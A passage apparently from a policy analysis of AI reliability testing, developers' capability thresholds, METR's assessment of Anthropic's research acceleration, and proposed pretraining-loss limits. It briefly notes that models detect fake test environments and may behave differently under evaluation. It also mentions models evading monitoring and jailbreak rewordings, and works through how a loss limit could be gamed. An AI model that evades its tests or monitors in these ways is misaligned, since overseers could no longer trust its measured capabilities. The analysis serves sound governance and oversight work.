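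If the numbers do not fit a bell curve, Levy and Perl would let the tester narrow the range of inputs until they do, and mark the rest as uncertified. This discloses the gap, but the certificate could cover easy conditions and exclude difficult ones such as fog. The first stage of the proposal is more useful. An authority could set a public limit of 1 in 1,000 for a less dangerous system and check it with ordinary trials, without assuming a bell curve.

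### Dependent trials, unusual inputs and attackers

The figure of 3,000 assumes that the trials are independent. Repeating a task may add little information. If an agent's success depends only on the task, as with the first agent in the opening example, then 130 perfect runs on 26 tasks count as 26 trials and rule out only failure rates above about 11%, not 2.3%. Failures can also be linked after release. Thousands of copies of one model share the same flaws, so an unusual date format could make all of them fail on the same morning, which a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 does not show.

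The trials must also resemble real use. In classical engineering, reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that this definition is hard to apply to agents, because nobody can list all the websites, tools and requests an agent will encounter, and people may disagree about what counts as a failure. For example, an agent might complete a refund correctly but skip the identity check. Running more trials of the same kind does not solve this problem. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) argues that a reliability figure applies to a specific combination of system, range of conditions and test design, not to a benchmark alone.

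A regulator can reduce the problem by having testers draw trials from records of actual use and limiting the certificate to one job. Levy and Perl would require a new test whenever the system or its use changes materially. They would also require a monitor that switches the system to a safe fallback if conditions go outside the tested range. Such a fallback is easier to design for a car than for an agent.

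Random testing, however extensive, does not protect a system against someone who looks for its failures. An attacker who makes 3,000 random attempts on a system with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, by the same arithmetic used to certify the system. Most attackers will do better than random. Levy and Perl cite research in which trivial changes of wording made leading language models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests at rates of 5–20%. If each new wording had an independent 5% chance of working, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding within 14 tries.

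Rabanser et al. and Levy and Perl both exclude attackers from their methods. Their numbers can support a claim about ordinary accidents, but a claim about security requires skilled people to try to break the system and report the worst thing they managed to do.

### Accuracy and robustness in Article 15

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but does not quantify any of them. Providers must state in the instructions for use how accurate their system is and which metrics they used. Levy and Perl point out that neither this article nor Article 9, on risk management, specifies what form the evidence must take.

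A company that sells CV-ranking software might report 95% accuracy because its tool agreed with experienced recruiters on 190 of 200 applications. With a sample of that size, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 91% to 97%. The reported figure also doesn't measure whether the tool would rank the same applicant differently if she used another CV template.

The Act's defenders can reasonably argue that failure rates belong in technical standards, because no single rate would suit both hiring software and a surgical robot. But the standards are late, and a law could require a sound testing procedure without setting numbers. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes that testers fix minimum results before running any tests and report each measure separately instead of combining them into one score. This would stop a provider from choosing its pass mark after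 seeing the results, or from using high accuracy to make up for broken rules.

Rabanser and colleagues add that the minimums should be higher for agents that act without human review. For the CV software, a regulator could ask the company to define a failure, state how many independent trials it ran, and give the upper end of the likely failure rate. For instance, the company could reformat 3,000 CVs without changing their content and count how many applicants entered or left the top five.

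## Dangerous-capability thresholds in developers' safety frameworks

In a safety framework, an AI developer describes abilities that would make a model dangerous and says which safeguards it will use if a model acquires them. Each of these abilities is a dangerous-capability threshold. Unlike a compute threshold, it refers to the danger directly, but somebody has to judge whether a model has crossed it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published a framework. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, and some laws now require them.

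### From a described ability to a safeguard

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) follows the usual sequence. The company works out how a model could cause severe harm and describes the minimum ability the model would need, which it calls a critical capability level. Staff then test a new frontier model for that ability before its first public release. They try to give the model suitable tools and extra computing power, because people who want to misuse it will do the same.

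Google DeepMind also sets an "alert threshold", meant to warn it that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches this threshold, experts judge how close it is to the critical level. If it has reached that level, the company adds safeguards, such as monitoring for misuse and stronger protection against theft. It also writes a safety case, which is an argument with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. The "appropriate governance function" then decides whether to release the model. If the experts think the model is still far from the critical level, the company may instead change the alert threshold. That is sensible when a test has proved too easy, but the company could also dismiss an alert this way.

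At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision. At OpenAI, the company's leadership decides, with advice from an internal Safety Advisory Group. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critical review, calls the framework's governance section thin and objects to its reliance on internal judgment. The objection also applies to Anthropic and OpenAI, because the people who decide there work for businesses that would lose money from a delay.

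### Biology, hacking and AI research

The table compares the thresholds in Google DeepMind's framework with those in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical.

| Subject | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Significant help for people with basic training; separately, replacing the rare experts needed for a new weapon | High: meaningful help for novices with known threats. Critical: helping experts create new ones, or doing all the work unaided | Help for groups with low to medium resources that adds expected harm "at severe scale" |
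| Cyberattacks | No threshold | High: removing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. Critical: finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems unaided | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| AI research | Replacing all its researchers at competitive cost, or doubling the pace of AI progress | High: like giving each researcher a skilled engineer as an assistant. Critical: full automation, or a generation's progress in a fifth of the 2024 time | Substantially faster progress than in the past; separately, replacing any of its AI research teams at similar cost |

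Anthropic's lower biological threshold covers AI that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". The company gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of such a background. Deciding what counts as "significantly", "serious" or "catastrophic" takes judgement, even with experimental results. Suppose testers ask 100 science graduates to plan the production of a harmless stand-in for a dangerous virus and let half of them use the model. Ten people succeed with the model and five without it. In groups of this size, the difference could well be due to chance. Even if it is real, somebody has to decide whether raising the success rate from 10% to 20% counts as significant help.

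A threshold of this kind also needs a baseline. Google DeepMind compares a model with a world without generative AI, OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic suggests the best models of 2023 in its threshold for new weapons. A fixed baseline is a good idea because if a company compared each model only with the one before, small improvements could add up to a great danger without any single one being significant. Google DeepMind partly gives up this advantage when it decides whether a risk is acceptable, because it may consider whether a rival's public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards.

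### The restriction of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's best-known restriction on a model came in April 2026, when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. The restriction did not follow from one of these thresholds, because Anthropic's policy has none for cyberattacks and, judging by its changelog, had none in April either.

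Finding a software flaw is different from exploiting it, which means turning it into a working attack. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but thought the practical gain in finding them was unclear. This supports the restriction, because a criminal needs a working attack. It is weaker evidence that early access helped defenders, who mainly need to find flaws to fix them. A seven-month lead also limits how long withholding one model can help, since models on the earlier trend would have caught up by about November.

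On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. No threshold had required the restriction or set the conditions for ending it, so outsiders had no stated standard for judging either decision.

OpenAI used a cyber threshold on 7 August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not "rule out critical cyber capabilities" in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It based this on several days of internal tests and on expert assessments. Under OpenAI's framework, a model at the Critical level needs safeguards during development, so the announcement came early enough to be useful. OpenAI was no longer confident that Astra fell below the threshold, but it had not shown that the model could do what the threshold describes.

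### Why the AI-research threshold is the hardest

Developers worry about AI that automates AI research because it could bring other dangerous abilities before anyone has prepared for them. Google DeepMind's lower threshold here applies when a model "has been used to accelerate AI development" and has made progress substantially faster. The company can therefore be sure that a model has crossed this threshold only after the acceleration has begun.

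Anthropic's threshold requires observed or expected progress in AI's overall capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. Automation must also plausibly be a substantial cause of the acceleration, in a way that makes further acceleration likely.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year triples the available compute and triples the efficiency of algorithms, for a combined gain of 9. Two normal years give a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. If compute still only triples, better algorithms must supply the rest:

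81 ÷ 3 = 27 = 3 × 3 × 3

That is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one year. Researchers who work twice as fast would therefore probably not be enough.

Gains in researchers' productivity can differ greatly from gains in the rate of AI progress, which also depends on compute and on whether researchers choose good experiments. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this means coding agents have made individual researchers more than twice as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls a reported fourfold gain very unlikely if it means that AI helps as much as having every employee do everything, including meetings, four times as fast.

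On 17 September 2026, shortly after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a coordinated slowdown, Anthropic proposed three measurements for the industry. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists them:

- how much AI research and development AI itself performs;
- how well people oversee the actions of AI agents;
- how a developer divides its compute among different kinds of work.

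The share of research that AI performs is difficult to define, because agents could write nearly all of a company's code while people still chose what to study. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, reports that Anthropic is concerned about AI moving from collaborating on research to leading it. Anthropic called compute one of the "most verifiable inputs" to AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) followed in November with a longer list of measures, including spending on agents compared with the cost of human labour, the number of experiments, and the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

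### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examined whether AI was speeding up the company's work. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

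METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, and the estimates behind it vary considerably.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's version of the Epoch index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
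| The same index under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

The lowest of the main estimates may be due to Anthropic's earlier scores being too low, or to its models being less specialised in benchmarks than other developers' models. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, so if the pace has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year.

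Readers cannot check the central conclusion, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public. METR reports that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's reason was that this information could speed up other developers. That is a serious concern because faster AI development is itself dangerous, but the redactions leave the public dependent on METR's judgment. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between safety and capabilities, at most about two months after proposing that developers measure how they allocate compute. Dropping the check so soon weakens the proposal.

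The redactions affected a close decision. In August, Anthropic's public risk report said that AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, in which the central estimate was just below two and the company thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

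Anthropic has since told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Cotra's reading seems better, because the policy requires only that Anthropic observe or expect a doubling and that automation be a plausible cause. But an estimate of 1.9 with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 cannot prove that the pace has doubled, and the estimate of 1.4 is evidence against a doubling.

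### Weak tests and movable thresholds

Simple tests can help to rule out a dangerous capability, but they cannot show that a model has one. A model that fails textbook questions about viruses is unlikely to guide somebody through making one, while a model that answers them all may still be useless in a laboratory. As models pass the easy tests, a developer loses its evidence of safety without gaining good evidence of danger. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged this problem in February, when it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its AI-research threshold but called the necessary assessments "more subjective than we would like". It sensibly responded by writing the report on sabotage risk that it would have had to write if the model had crossed the threshold. Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested, and METR reported in November that recent models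 often notice when a test environment looks fake.

Outside reviewers have sometimes found the developers' arguments weak. METR (2026) judged in May that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey had too few participants and poorly framed questions. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI does not say how confident it must be that its safeguards work, and that the framework therefore "isn't much of a commitment".

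The companies can also rewrite the thresholds that bind them. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Under the July version, the AI-research threshold is not crossed if AI speeds up research but other factors slow progress by as much. For example, it would not be crossed if AI doubled the pace of progress while a chip shortage halved it. Anthropic argues that the slowdown might continue to cancel the acceleration. It might, but the shortage could also end suddenly, and the safeguards would then be late. The company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

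The February version made a larger change. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had originally committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute called that pledge the core of the company's safety effort. The current policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it makes no unconditional promise to follow the recommendations. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead and cannot show that catastrophic risk is contained.

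This defence is partly persuasive, since one company cannot make an industry safe. But a promise that depends on rivals' behaviour is least useful in a close race, when the pressure to neglect safety is greatest. Anthropic also says that fixed lists of tests and safeguards soon become outdated. Google DeepMind says that the science of risk assessment is still developing and that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

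### Laws that require a framework

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require large developers to publish a safety framework, but only California's requirement is in force so far. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice commit to writing a framework and submitting it to the Commission's AI Office. A provider that does not sign must show in another way that it meets the AI Act's duties on systemic risk.

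Under SB 53, California can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation from a developer that breaks the promises in its safety framework. But the law lets developers choose their own thresholds, and a developer can raise one it finds inconvenient if it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days.

The document a state enforces may also differ from the developer's better-known safety framework. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to meet the California and EU requirements, and says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also addresses legal requirements in separate documents.

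Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that transparency is no longer enough and that governments need to do more. The company's scaling policy suggests that third parties should decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough. These third parties could stop companies from judging themselves, but they would need to see the kind of evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report.

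## Pretraining loss as a proposed limit on development

Dangerous-capability thresholds depend heavily on judgment. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants developers to agree on limits based partly on a number they can measure during training. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November, recommends pretraining loss, the average error a base model makes in predicting text it has not seen. Twelve days later, Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit, and published the company's own loss curve.

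### From predictions to perplexity

A base model reads text one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. To measure its loss, a tester takes a text that was not in the training data, notes the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and calculates:

loss = average of −ln p over all the tokens

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose the text has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 90%, 50% and 10%. The values of −ln p are 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, so the loss is their average, 1.03, and the perplexity is 2.8. On average, the model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. A model that gave every token in the text a probability of 100% would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

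OpenAI reports "log-perplexity", another name for loss. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, lists the abilities that the company associates with each level. The table's conversion to perplexity assumes natural logarithms, which are usual in machine learning. With base-2 logarithms, GPT-3.5's perplexity would be 1.99 instead of 2.69, but the order of the models would be the same.

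| Loss | Perplexity | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 2.69 | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 2.48 | GPT-4: effective step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 2.14 | Solving open mathematical problems, one after another |
| 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | A forecast: new abilities that nobody yet has tests for |

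Small differences in loss compound over many tokens. The typical probability of the correct token rose only from 37% to 47% between GPT-3.5 and the model that began solving open problems. But a fall of 0.23 in the loss makes a 1,000-token passage about 10¹⁰⁰ times more probable.

OpenAI has tracked its models' loss privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Since GPT-3.5, the company has measured loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes that quotes OpenAI staff, records their joke that "a model is its monorepo loss" (a monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code). Using private code largely avoids the contamination that spoils many benchmarks, but outsiders cannot repeat the measurement.

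### Why two companies' losses are hard to compare

Developers use different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. Suppose two models both give the word "payroll" a probability of 25% at the same point in a text. One model's tokenizer keeps the word whole, while the other's cuts it into "pay" and "roll".

| | One token | Two tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 25% | 50%, then 50% |
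| Total of −ln p | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Loss per token | 1.39 | 0.69 |
| Perplexity | 4 | 2 |
| Loss per letter | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The models predict the word equally well, but one has twice the perplexity of the other. A tester can remove the difference by dividing the total by the number of letters or bytes instead of the number of tokens. The same problem can arise between models from one company. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

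OpenAI and Anthropic also test on different texts. Each uses its own code, and repetitive code is easier to predict than varied code. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's warning that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable, not their heights. Even the slopes are only roughly comparable, because a tokenizer that halves the loss per token also halves every drop in that loss.

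### Pachocki's proposal and his reasons

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) quotes the proposal as calling for "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. 杨 gives the example of a new generation of tools for monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. After meeting the milestone, developers could continue to the next limit.

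Pachocki argues that most uses of modern AI draw on intelligence that comes from pretraining. He describes pretraining as building a compressor, which is equivalent to building a predictor, because a token can be stored in fewer bits if the model gave it a high probability. Predicting the next line of a proof or a program well requires some grasp of how proofs and programs work. On this view, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning mainly bring out abilities that the base model already has, so limiting the base model would also limit everything built on it.

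Pachocki is also worried about timing. AI has begun to contribute ideas for pretraining algorithms, and he thinks many fundamental advances could come in quick succession, as early as 2027. Monitoring methods would probably not improve as fast, and models are likely to get better at noticing when they are being tested. This is a good reason to want a limit that doesn't depend on a list of dangerous abilities, such as stopping at a given pretraining loss, because developers cannot write capability thresholds for abilities nobody has imagined.

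Loss also has an advantage over training compute, because it falls when developers find better algorithms or data. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, most Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and often far less. These models, some of which advanced the frontier, fall below the compute threshold in the US state laws.

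Larsen and colleagues list four difficulties that Pachocki himself acknowledges. Losses are hard to compare between developers, do not correspond to practical tests, and do not reflect advances outside pretraining. The fourth is that nobody knows the lowest possible loss, which is above zero because part of any text is unpredictable, such as a file name that a programmer chose on a whim. For OpenAI's code, a fall in loss from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable error if the lowest possible loss were 0.60, but only 17% if it were 0.30.

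The weak connection between loss and practical tests makes it hard to choose a limit. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, who said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI could associate a loss of 0.76 with new mathematics only after a model had produced some. Developers would therefore have to set a limit cautiously, without knowing what it would prevent.

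### The acceleration since February 2026

OpenAI published losses for 13 models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two connected straight lines to these losses, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Scaling laws suggest that the decline should instead slow, because each further reduction in loss normally takes a larger increase in compute.

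A developer would need more than three and a half years to lower its pretraining loss from 0.76 to 0.68 at the earlier rate, but about six months at the recent rate. Six months leaves little time to build and test new monitoring tools.

OpenAI's recent pretraining gains may come from catching up on delayed work rather than from AI speeding up pretraining research. In *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a pseudonymous commenter argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms. The chart fits this account, since it shows little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. If OpenAI was catching up, its average rate over the whole period may be a better guide to future progress. Loss fell from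 0.99 to 0.76 in roughly four years, or about 0.06 a year, and at that rate the step from 0.76 to 0.68 would take well over a year.

The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI admits that its test set is small, and recent models train more on code, which could lower their loss on a test made of code. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* tested open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on code, web text and other material. Results on the different kinds of text correlated strongly, which weakens the objection about code but not the one about the small test set. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's most recent internal model also had a much lower loss than its predecessors. The recent fall is therefore probably real, but nine months of data from one company are not enough to establish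 a lasting trend.

### What a limit on loss would miss

Kaplan still calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and he is eager to work with other developers on shared measures. He also agrees about the danger, and writes that developers must avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight.

His main evidence against a limit based on loss is that some models have nearly equal losses but very different abilities. The table gives his figures for four OpenAI models, as listed in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

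| Model | Loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o on the index, although their losses differ by only 0.002. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show a smaller effect, with scores of 130, 133 and 140 at almost the same loss.

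Pachocki could reply that he proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and that reinforcement learning achieves more when it starts from a better base model. Both points are fair, but they mean developers cannot rely on loss alone, and a regulator would need at least one measure of the finished model.

A limit on loss would also give developers a reason to make their models look worse. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) reports Kaplan's view that a developer could easily raise its measured loss by adjusting how it trains, without weakening the model. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model gives Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite on any text containing a Z, but it could otherwise be extremely capable.

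A more practical trick would be to partially suppress a few tokens. Suppose a developer altered its base model to give certain tokens a probability of one in a million instead of 50%, and those tokens made up 0.6% of the test code. Each would add about 13.1 to the total loss, raising the average by about 0.08. A model with a loss of 0.68 would then appear to have a loss of 0.76, and the developer could undo the change later in training. An inspector who saw the loss for each token would notice this change, though subtler ones might go unnoticed. Larsen and colleagues also consider loss open to manipulation, but less so than a promise to write a convincing safety case, because loss is at least a concrete number.

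Kaplan's remaining objection is that developers would respond to a limit on pretraining by doing more reinforcement learning. The Rupture Brief quotes him as writing that this "may be a more dangerous path". Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. This is a good reason to be careful with reinforcement learning, but it is weaker evidence that a cap would make matters worse, because developers were already expanding reinforcement learning without a cap and nobody has measured how much more they would do under one.

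Lorica points out that developers could also spend the waiting period looking for better ways to pretrain. The limit would stop them from training a model below a given loss, but not from preparing to do so. Progress could jump once they met the milestone and the limit moved.

### Alternatives to a limit on loss alone

Kaplan wants developers to track three measures alongside loss: the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Overall capability would have distinguished o3 from GPT-4o. The ability to evade monitoring is closest to the purpose of the limits, since a model that can hide its actions is dangerous even if its general score is modest. The research speedup is hard to measure, as METR's wide range of estimates for Anthropic showed. Developers can forecast loss before training, but they would know the other three measures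 only after training at least part of a model.

Others would limit the inputs to AI research instead of its results. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose restricting the compute that companies use to make AI more capable. Such a rule could cover reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. It needs a definition of "capabilities activities" that reasonable experts would apply the same way, and it must still slow progress when companies relabel their work. Westover and Sheffield accept that some harmless work will count against the limit, because they think it is worse to miss work that speeds up AI.

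Larsen and colleagues assessed the simplest version of Pachocki's idea, a promise not to train models with lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They concluded that it would be good, though less good than other ways of slowing development, and that it could be part of a larger set of limits. That seems reasonable, since the measure covers pretraining well but hardly covers the stage of training that follows.

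### How much a cap might slow progress

Ivanov tried to estimate how quickly models would improve if pretraining loss stayed fixed. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and a trillion parameters. He measured the loss of each one's base model on text from after all the models' training data ended, and adjusted the figures so that they did not depend on the tokenizer. He then fitted an equation of this form:

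index score = a + b × loss + c × release date

The value of c is the yearly improvement at a fixed loss. It came out at 6.9 points on the Epoch index (95% interval 4.8–9.0). The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same era, so improvement at a fixed loss was about half as fast:

6.9 ÷ 13.3 ≈ 52%

The 95% interval for this share is 35% to 75%. If the result holds for the leading developers, a cap on loss could at most roughly halve the rate of progress, so a gain of ten points would take about 17 months instead of nine. That delay would be substantial, but it would not give developers several years to improve their monitoring if they needed that long.

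The equation accounts for about 90% of the variation in scores. The estimate changed little when Ivanov used different kinds of text, though restricting the data to one developer's models could change it more. But he is not sure that the estimate applies to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, especially under a cap. If they could improve their models only through later training and extra computation at the time of use, they would put more money into both, so the true slowdown could be less than half.

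An error in the other direction is also possible, because developers of open-weight models can train on the outputs of stronger closed models. Some of the improvement at a fixed loss may therefore come from better pretraining at other companies, which an industry-wide cap would also have slowed. OpenAI's history suggests that a cap can do very little in some periods. Mowshowitz observes that almost all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from training after pretraining and from the shift to reasoning models. A cap at GPT-4's loss would have had little effect on most of that progress.

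### Who would check the numbers

Each company currently measures its models' loss on its own private code. The Rupture Brief notes that neither Pachocki's post nor a later OpenAI essay on limits, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, names an outside verifier. Altman has said that discussing perplexity could further the safety standards that companies agreed to develop under the White House Accord, but that does not yet make anyone responsible for checking the measurements.

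An outside verifier would need both access to the base model and technical skill to run the test. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* describes how that company, which trains its own models, measured the losses of several open-weight base models on private code. Magic could not do the same for Claude, Gemini or GPT because their base models are not openly available. Even with the open models, it found faults in some of the software that runs them and asked another company to confirm its figures.

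Kaplan's reply raises the possibility of placing outside evaluators inside the companies. Anthropic plans to host evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. After the October assessment, METR could disclose whether its findings depended on redacted evidence, but not the evidence itself. Loss might be easier to report on, because an evaluator could confirm that a model's loss was above the limit without publishing anything about how the company trained the model.

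A common test could also put every developer on one scale. The verifier would collect code and other text written after every model's training data ended, as Ivanov did, and keep it secret. It would run each base model on this text at the developer's premises, calculate the loss per byte, and look for tokens with suspiciously low probabilities. The verifier would also have to confirm that the developer had not kept a better model out of the test. The chart Anthropic published on 4 December includes unreleased internal models from August, September and November 2026, and the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model.
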